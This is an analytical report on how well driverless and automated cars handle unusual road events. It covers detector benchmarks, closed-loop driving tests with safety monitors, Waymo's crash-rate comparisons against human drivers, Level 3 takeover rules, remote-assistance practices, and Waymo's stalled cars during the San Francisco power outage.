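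Benchmarks could also understate how well a detector would do, because test makers like difficult objects and an ordinary road may present easier ones. Without a record of what cars meet, no one can weight the kinds of object correctly or know the direction of the error. A benchmark can only establish that a detector finds certain objects better than another detector does, or that it fails when the streets change. A bad result is therefore often more informative than a good one. UNO's collapse on ISSU rules out relying on it in a new city without retraining, but SAFe's success on the same images does not show that it would work in another city.

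### Driving models on rare scenes

Tests of whole driving models measure whether the car responds correctly, without testing a detector separately. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes Waymo's dataset for such tests, which has 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, of events that occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%, including roadworks, debris and special vehicles. If 0.03% of frames were anomalous, about 20 times the share assumed in the false-alarm calculation above, only 2.8% of the frames flagged by a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would be anomalous.

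A model gets camera video and must propose a path. Waymo had people rate possible paths, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how closely the model's proposal matches the ones they preferred. This is fairer than comparing the proposal with the original driver's path, since there may be several good ways round a fallen branch. But the test is open-loop, meaning the model's choice doesn't affect what happens next, so a model that brakes half a second late sees the same next frame as one that brakes in time. A model can also score well by slowing down for reasons unrelated to the branch.

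*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) adds long-tail scenes from Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, and checks whether a model's planned path agrees with its written reasoning. It finds that the models' paths do not yet follow their reasoning. If a model's written reasoning mentions debris ahead but its planned path continues straight on, the model has detected the anomaly and failed to respond, so a better detector would not help.

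In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what it encounters next. Fail2Drive, a closed-loop test built on CARLA, pairs ordinary routes with matching ones that contain something unusual. Across seven driving models, performance was 16.3% lower on average on the unusual routes. BridgeDrive, one of the strongest models in the comparison in *AutoAgent0* (2026), succeeded on 95% of the ordinary routes but only 75% of the unusual ones. These results show that unfamiliar events still cause many failures in research models, but not whether the models failed to notice the events or had no good response to them. Researchers therefore also need experiments in which a monitor can intervene.

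### Alarms that act on the car

Sinha and colleagues proposed an anomaly monitor in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). When it raises an alarm, a language model chooses between continuing and heading for a place to stop. A separate planner then works out the path.

*AutoAgent0* compares an adaptation of this idea with other monitors on Fail2Drive, all attached to the same driving model, SparseDriveV2. Each set-up drove 160 routes once, half of them ordinary and half unusual:

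| Monitor | Successful routes out of 160 |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| Slows down when the driving model is uncertain | 74 |
| Adaptation of Sinha and colleagues' method | 78 |
| The same, with a larger set of manoeuvres | 98 |
| AutoAgent0 | 134 |

With the uncertainty monitor, the car completed 28 fewer routes overall, so, apart from random variation between runs, it failed at least 28 routes that it had completed without the monitor. This is a rough lower limit on the number of harmful interventions. The comparison doesn't show how many stops were needless, and the published results for these monitors don't include collisions. *AutoAgent0* suggests that the adaptation of Sinha and colleagues' method intervened too often for the car to make progress on these routes. The original method may have worked better in the setting it was designed for, so the adaptation's poor result is only weak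 evidence against it.

Some warnings also had no effect. Some were too brief to trigger any action, because alarms had to persist before the system responded. In other cases the monitor proposed a correction, but the software kept the original path because it had a higher score.

A second experiment adds the parts of AutoAgent0 to the driving model one at a time. Its figures average ordinary and unusual routes over three runs:

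| Set-up | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rules that reject unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| The same, plus a second check of what is in the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| The same, plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| All of these, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Rejecting unsafe paths cut collisions by 79%, but the success rate also fell, because a car that rejects every path can only brake or wait. Many of the avoided collisions must have become stops or timeouts. Some of those stops were probably right, but the car had no way to start driving again. With the second check, the car triggered a recovery 54 times per kilometre. Adding manoeuvres such as reversing or pulling out round an obstacle reduced this to 20 times per kilometre and let the car complete many routes it would otherwise have failed,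 but led to more collisions than braking alone.

The second check looks most like a detector. It compares camera and lidar data to remove false detections and add missed objects, and it raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. But its developers had trained extra modules for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the gain comes from finding objects better and is little evidence that the check recognises novelty. The monitors that reacted to uncertainty or anomaly made performance worse. AutoAgent0 also consults a large language model for recoveries, with a delay on the order of seconds, during which a real car would keep moving.

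*Check Your Blind Spots* tests braking in isolation. Its method identifies where an imaginary object would change the planner's decision and runs an ordinary object detector on those parts of the image. In 465 simulated drives it had two preventable collisions, while four alternatives had between five and eight. With so few collisions, chance could account for the difference. According to the paper, the experiment describes braking behaviour, "not driving safety".

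The last row of the *AutoAgent0* table gives the most direct evidence of what limits the car most. In that test, the simulator's own record of every object replaced the car's view of the scene, and no detector could improve on that record. The success rate rose by 6.9 percentage points, and *AutoAgent0* concludes that perception was the main remaining bottleneck. Yet the recovery manoeuvres had added 9.4 points without any improvement in perception, and the car still failed on almost a tenth of the routes with perfect information.

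## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driving on public roads, unlike driving in a simulator, exposes a car to events that nobody chose in advance. Waymo's cars have driven far enough with nobody at the wheel for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. This comparison helps test the claim that cars cannot operate without a driver on open roads unless they can reliably detect unfamiliar events.

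### Services with nobody at the wheel

Waymo says it operates in 15 American metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of its miles carried no passenger.

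Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest cities. The service areas are fairly small. The one in Los Angeles covered a little over 310 square kilometres in September, although Waymo then added about 650 square kilometres across five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, and the company suspended its freeway rides in November 2026.

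Several other companies carry passengers. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened a service in Las Vegas in 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. Tesla started in Austin the same year with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Rides with a monitor are weaker evidence of how safely the car drives itself, because the monitor may stop it before a mistake becomes a crash. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis.

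Outsiders cannot compare these companies' crash rates with Waymo's. American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but they don't have to report mileage. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and its American competitors do not, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Almost all the evidence on crash rates is therefore about Waymo.

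### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

On its public data hub, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 170.7 million at the end of 2025. It compares the crashes it reported to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways from both datasets.

The comparison needs two main corrections. People don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo had to report even a scratch until June 2025, when NHTSA set a minimum amount of damage for reporting. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. For injury crashes, it also assumes that human drivers leave 32% unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without that correction,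 the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%.

The other correction concerns streets. If $r_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

$$b = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the city centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the fair human benchmark is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

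These are the results for crashes with any reported injury:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

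The overall figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If crashes occur independently and the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures imply three against an expected 58, a reduction of 95% with an interval from about 85% to 99%. This interval is wider because it rests on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication, so the true count could be slightly higher.

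The reductions vary a great deal by type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

These counts include crashes regardless of fault but leave out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. For example, if a Waymo car stops for no good reason and the driver behind swerves into someone else, the crash is missing from the comparison.

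The methods have been stable for some years. In 2024, Waymo researchers led by Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 comparison, also peer-reviewed, covered 56.7 million miles and introduced the breakdown into eleven crash types.

### Independent checks

Waymo employees wrote those studies, and the company has an interest in the result. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports, which avoids relying on crashes being reported. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were nearly as large, 86% and 90%, when compared with drivers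 of the newest cars. But Waymo collaborated on this research too.

The best independent check comes from the IIHS. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports that all Level 4 operators filed from July 2021 to December 2024. They found 977 incidents after removing duplicates, and 736 after excluding those that happened off public roads, those with the automation switched off, and those that weren't really crashes. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Only 159 met that standard, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car.

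Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent than for human drivers. Only two Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle in a two-vehicle crash, a rate 91% below the human one. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but it is based on only three crashes and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data don't show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the human one.

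The result also depends on the area the human benchmark covers. For San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its own towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's method seems closer to a fair comparison, but it gives the company a lot of influence over the benchmark it is judged against. Waymo's own count of 0.67 is still 47% lower than the IIHS benchmark, even though that comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because the benchmark omits unreported injuries.

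Teoh and colleagues are not entirely independent of Waymo either. They rely on the company's mileage figures and on operators' own accounts of crashes, and Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for such studies with several researchers who also worked on Waymo's own papers. Still, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold for its true crash rate to match the human rate.

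Another objection is that an empty car has nobody in it to injure, and the car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of crashes that injured someone, which was 66% for human drivers, 28% for all driverless cars, and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. They can't explain the lower rate of airbag deployments, which Waymo points out do not depend on whether anyone is inside.

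Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, so it needs no mileage data and covers every American operator. It can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. A language model sorted the written accounts of driverless crashes into the categories used in a national sample of human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human crashes, depending on the definitions. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Both results fit those of the IIHS.

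The answer might change with the group of human drivers used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues note that the average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is impossible to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A report by the group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars and found fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls that finding wrong. Waymo's whole record includes only about three serious crashes, so any claim that its serious-crash rate is higher than another group's depends heavily on how the benchmark counts such crashes.

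Removing the driver also does not automatically produce a low crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate over about a million miles. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had a significantly higher rate than human drivers over about 750,000 miles.

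### Too few miles to settle deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman estimates that it will need a billion miles.

In the four cities covered by the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. To show at the usual 5% level that its rate is lower than the human rate, Waymo would need to have had no more than one, because a fleet with the human rate has a 6% chance of two or fewer. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, the expected number would be three, and Waymo would have one or none only about 20% of the time.

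At a billion miles, the expected numbers are 22 and 11 and the threshold is 14, so the safer fleet would pass about 85% of the time. Koopman's figure is thus about right for a car that halves the risk, and a car that cut deaths by 90% would need fewer miles. The rule of three does not apply here because it covers only records with no events.

### What low crash rates say about detection

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that driverless cars can operate without waiting for better detectors, at least in five large urban areas. It is much weaker evidence on whether the cars recognise unfamiliar events, respond safely without recognising them, or rarely encounter them.

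Let $\lambda$ be the number of unfamiliar events a fleet meets per million miles and $d$ the share that its cars recognise as unfamiliar. If $q_1$ is the chance of a crash after recognition and $q_0$ the chance without it, the crash rate from such events is

$$c = \lambda\,\big[\,d\,q_1 + (1-d)\,q_0\,\big]$$

A crash database contains only $c$. Three invented fleets with very different abilities can have the same value:

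| Invented fleet | Events per million miles, $\lambda$ | Share recognised, $d$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Crashes per million miles, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good detector | 100 | 95% | 0 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Handles events without recognising them | 100 | 0% | Never applies | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Seldom meets them | 5 | 0% | Never applies | 2% | 0.1 |

If the fleets moved to a city with 100 unfamiliar events per million miles, the first two fleets' rates would stay the same, but the sheltered fleet's would rise from 0.1 to 2.0. That is three times Waymo's present rate for all injury crashes.

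Waymo argues on its hub that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they handled difficult situations badly, because they drive millions of miles a week and meet such situations regularly. Its examples are a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. These are dangerous but familiar hazards that any developer would train and test for. The low crash rates are therefore good evidence that the cars handle common hazards well, but much weaker evidence that they handle unusual ones, such as a canoe in the road.

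Expansion to new cities is a better test of whether Waymo's injury rate is low only because its cars drive in easy conditions. The rate has stayed low in Austin and Atlanta, which Waymo entered years after Phoenix, and each new city with a low rate makes that explanation less likely. But Waymo chooses the cities, and it says none of the five in the comparison has appreciable snowfall. Denver, where it opened to the public in September 2026, should be more informative because it gets snow.

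A car that often failed to notice solid obstacles would presumably hit some of them, and Waymo had only two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72. But many human crashes of this kind are caused by speeding, drinking or falling asleep, so a car could avoid most of them without being good at spotting debris. Teoh and colleagues also excluded incidents in which a car ran over small road debris. This is reasonable in a study of crash rates, but it removes some of the cases most relevant to detection.

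If Waymo's cars often braked hard for false alarms, such as odd shadows, the drivers behind should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often, with an interval for the ratio from 0.35 to 1.03. This makes frequent hard braking for false alarms unlikely, but the detector could still raise many alarms to which the car responds gently, by slowing down a little or asking a person for advice.

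Even a closer reading of the crash reports would reveal little about whether the car found anything unusual, because operators write the accounts and have no duty to record it. They leave out plainer facts too. Jang found 512 crashes in which a separate field of the report named a police agency, but in 237 of these the written account didn't mention the police and so read like a minor incident.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

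Human drivers don't all make the same mistakes. If an underpass floods, some drive in, while others turn round or stay at home. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, and this may not show up in their average crash rate for a long time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a certain kind of flood once in 10 million miles and has a 10% chance of an injury crash each time. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about 27 such floods and have about three crashes, too few to stand out among its total of 183. If a single storm then exposed 1,000 cars to the same kind of flood in one afternoon, the expected number of crashes would be 100, even though the cars had not changed. That is more than half of the fleet's total over its whole history.

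This example also shows a weakness in the confidence intervals, which treat crashes as independent. If a shared fault can cause many crashes at once, the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest, and the data may not yet include any such event. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, since splitting them would leave too few for each. A new release could therefore introduce a fault while most of the miles in the average still came from older software.

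Shared software also has advantages. An operator can stop every car when the first one gets into trouble, and a correction reaches the whole fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn about floods separately. Waymo has stopped its cars this way in Atlanta. By July 2026, Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) was linking to a report that the company had suspended service there because its cars had trouble with floods. Waymo's injury rate in Atlanta is 87% below the human benchmark and its rate of serious crashes there rounds to zero, but these rates do not count rides that the company cancelled.

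### What operators would have to record

To tell the three invented fleets apart, researchers would need a record of encounters with unusual events, including the great majority that end without a crash. For each encounter, the record would have to include what the event was, whether the car flagged it and how many seconds in advance, what the car did, and whether a person helped remotely. It would also need the software version and the miles driven in each kind of weather and on each kind of road. Waymo publishes mileage by location, but neither its hub nor the federal crash reports contain such a record.

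A record of unusual events can't rely only on the car's own alarms, because it would omit any event the car failed to notice. People could review a random sample of drives instead, but this is slow. If unusual events occur once every 10,000 miles, reviewers would need to watch about three million miles of recordings to find 300 of them, which would take 120,000 hours at 25 mph.

A cheaper method borrows from biologists who count fish by catching them twice. The operator runs a second, separately built search over the same recordings after the drives. Say the car flagged $n_1$ events, the later search found $n_2$, and $m$ were on both lists. The estimated total is

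$$N \approx \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

If the car flagged 80 events, the search found 50, and 40 were found by both, the estimated total is 100 events, so the car recognised about 80% of them. This works only if the two methods miss different things. If both overlook grey objects on grey tarmac, the estimated total will be too low and the car will appear to recognise a larger share of events than it does. Human reviewers would still have to check a small random sample to find out how often both methods miss the same events.

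## How often automated cars ask people for help

Operators don't publish how often their cars recognise unusual events, but the number of requests for human help is a partial substitute. A car makes a request when it detects a problem and does not resolve it alone. The person who responds may be in the driver's seat, as at Level 3, or in an office on another continent.

### The takeover request at Level 3

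*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that steer and control speed on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The amended text allows speeds up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original version, which took effect in January 2021.

While driving, the system continuously checks itself for faults and checks how far ahead its sensors can reliably recognise a target. When the driver needs to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and shuts off any film or game on the car's own screens. The driver then has at least ten seconds to do so. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop while warning other traffic. After a severe failure, it can begin that manoeuvre without waiting.

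Some transition demands are easy to foresee, such as the one before a motorway exit. The United Nations regulation also defines an "unplanned event" as one that is unknown to the system in advance but assumed to be very likely to happen at some point. Its examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A manufacturer can build a separate check for each of these without a general detector of novelty. But the regulation also requires the system to manage all situations while it is active, including those not on the list.

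At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds the driver is given to take over. The regulation counts a collision as imminent when avoiding it would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, which for a stationary object at that speed means within about 130 metres. If the car first recognises a fallen crate 250 metres ahead, it has room to brake but not to give the driver the full ten seconds, so it has to slow down or steer round the crate itself. The driver is a useful backup for rain, roadworks and exits, but of little use when an object appears late. Britain's transport department has questioned whether ten seconds is enough even for an orderly handover.

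Each car must record its interactions with the driver, so data on takeovers exist. Makers do not appear to have published totals, and nobody outside the companies can say how often Level 3 drivers were asked to take over or how often they ignored the request.

### Why Mercedes and BMW went back to Level 2

Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot, one of the few Level 3 systems, in the United States from 2023. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, it worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Buyers paid for the hardware, plus $2,500 a year to use the system. In January 2026 Mercedes left it off the refreshed S-Class, a decision that electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) describes as a pause.

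Mercedes's reasons were commercial and legal. WardsAuto reports that the company had reassessed the system's value to customers and American regulation, which requires certification state by state. Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature* relays two more, middling demand and high production costs. BMW has made a similar move. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3 as a former product and says that BMW's current Level 2 system drives hands-off on motorways at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost. The firm expects Level 3 to remain a small niche to 2030.

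None of these accounts mentions detection, but it could still have mattered indirectly. A system that lets its owner watch a film only in slow traffic on a clear day is hard to sell for $2,500 a year, and at least some of those limits presumably reflect what the sensors and software could handle. State law can explain why Drive Pilot worked in only two states, but not why it needed daylight. InsideEVs reports that the Mercedes replacement also drives on city streets, provided that the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road. It can go to more places because the driver is watching the road again, at no cost to Mercedes. A maker also has a motive to blame demand before its own technology. Still, the published reasons are cost and demand, and it is an inference that poor detection contributed to Drive Pilot's end.

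### How a driverless car requests advice

At Level 4 the backup person is somewhere else. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how their remote staff work, and their answers are probably the fullest public account of the practice. Staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, give a truck the sort of context that a dispatcher gives a human driver, for example about an unusual road closure, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other companies describe much the same process:

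1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. Waymo says its cars may do this even when they could confidently proceed. Motional's cars attach a plan of their own.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo the agent must hold a certificate for that type of request.
3. The car remains in charge while it waits. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly by then.
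4. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. If no answer comes or the connection drops, the car should find a safe place to stop. When advice cannot solve the problem, Motional may send somebody to the car.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. The companies stress their automated driving systems remain responsible for the driving.

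Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while a remote operator was driving, one into a metal fence in July 2025 and one into a construction barricade at about 9 mph in January 2026. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo stated in a February 2026 letter that nobody had used it outside training.

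Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### What the companies disclosed, and what they withheld

All seven companies refused to give the number that matters most here, which is how often their cars request help. Waymo called it a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Most were more forthcoming about the delay on the connection:

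| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 from American centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 |

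The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these delays as a safety risk because danger on the road can arise within tenths of a second. That concern applies more to remote driving than to remote advice. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and answer, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second of delay changes little. It also says that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. That seems right, but it means that if a car overlooks a hazard until the last second, a remote agent can't make up for it, however good the connection.

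Staffing gives a rough idea of how much help the cars can be getting. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week and provided over 400,000 rides, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in the Philippines. Seventy people around the clock make 11,760 agent-hours a week, or

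$$\frac{11{,}760 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}}{4{,}000{,}000\ \text{miles}} \approx 10.6\ \text{seconds of staff time per mile.}$$

At an average of 25 mph, a car takes 144 seconds to drive a mile. If Waymo's numbers are right, agents could attend to each car for at most about 7% of its driving time, even if they never paused, which is too little for them to be steering the fleet remotely.

The ceiling is much less useful for estimating the number of requests. If an answer takes 30 seconds, agents who are busy half the time handle one request every 5.7 miles, while agents who are busy a twentieth of the time handle one every 57 miles. Waymo states in its letter that the cars settle a "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers, so the cars send far more requests than the agents handle. Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin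 is clean.

The same figures work out to less than two minutes of paid agent time per ride, which suggests that wages for remote staff are not what limits driverless services.

Waymo also says that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, but gives no starting or finishing value. Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles and that about 6% do now, which it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Because these are shares of all interactions, the percentage could have fallen without any drop in obstacle requests. For example, 90 such requests would be 90% of 100 interactions but 6% of 1,500. Motional's explanation is more interesting than its percentages because it credits the improvement to what the cars can do about an obstacle. The cars must already have been noticing the obstacles in 2022 to request help with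 them.

### California's disengagement reports

California has an older public record of people taking over from automated cars. From the mid-2010s, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated cars on the state's roads to report their test mileage and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement is a switch out of automated mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Each entry gives the cause in a few words and records whether the driver or the system initiated the switch.

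Journalists' old rankings of companies by miles per disengagement mean little, because the figure depends on where a company tests and when its drivers take over, as well as on the car. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tests in the centre of San Francisco and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. The other tests in a quiet suburb and tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely. The first might report a disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second every 50,000. Each company also judges for itself which takeovers safety required, and can improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

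The reports also omit miles driven in commercial service and remote advice, which matter most for a driverless service. They cover only testing, and a car that gets remote advice stays in automated mode, so the advice does not count as a disengagement. A company could report almost no disengagements even if its cars requested help on every trip.

These reports also include cases that counts of remote requests cannot capture, in which the test driver took over although the system had raised no alarm. These cases matter for detection because the driver may have seen trouble that the car missed. But many of these takeovers are precautions, and the short descriptions rarely make clear what the car had detected. Researchers would need the driving logs to identify the real misses.

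### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In videos described by Fortune, some stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. The mayor heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and called the company's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

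Waymo explained why its cars had stopped three days after the outage, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers left cars standing on streets that were already jammed. Several experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection.

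When cars request help faster than agents can respond, the backlog keeps growing. If the available agents can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, almost no car waits. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits half an hour. The waiting cars also block the cars behind them, which may then request help too.

Waymo's own figures suggest that a simple shortage of agents does not fully explain the slow answers. Spread over six hours, the 7,000 crossings come to about 19 a minute. If every one had required confirmation, 70 agents would each have had one request every 3.6 minutes. However, the 7,000 excludes cars that did not get across, and the 70 is a worldwide figure for the following February, so fewer agents were free to help San Francisco. Either the requests bunched up far more than this, or few agents held the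 right certificate, or something else slowed the answers.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested possible reasons the cars got stuck, before Waymo gave its account. The network might have failed, the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or the software that sorts and assigns requests might have handled the overload badly. He has seen poor queue management elsewhere in the industry, and he noticed that some of the stuck cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so somebody would have had to free them in the right order. Waymo's mention of a backlog fits the third explanation best, but it does not rule out the others.

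The four stages show fairly clearly that the trouble lay in getting confirmation from people. The cars noticed the dark signals and could correctly treat them as four-way stops, as they did in thousands of crossings. When they were unsure, they asked for confirmation, but the requests came faster than people could answer them. An added warning that the situation was unusual would have changed nothing, because the requests already conveyed that. By the test this report applies to incidents, missed detection was therefore not the limit.

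However, an excess of alarms was part of the problem. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, when the fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. At full scale they resemble the false alarms in the benchmark arithmetic, which are harmless individually but unmanageable in total. Dark traffic lights are not rare. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power "all the time". But the number of lights dark at once was unusual, which Waymo could see from its queue of requests but a single car at one intersection could not detect.

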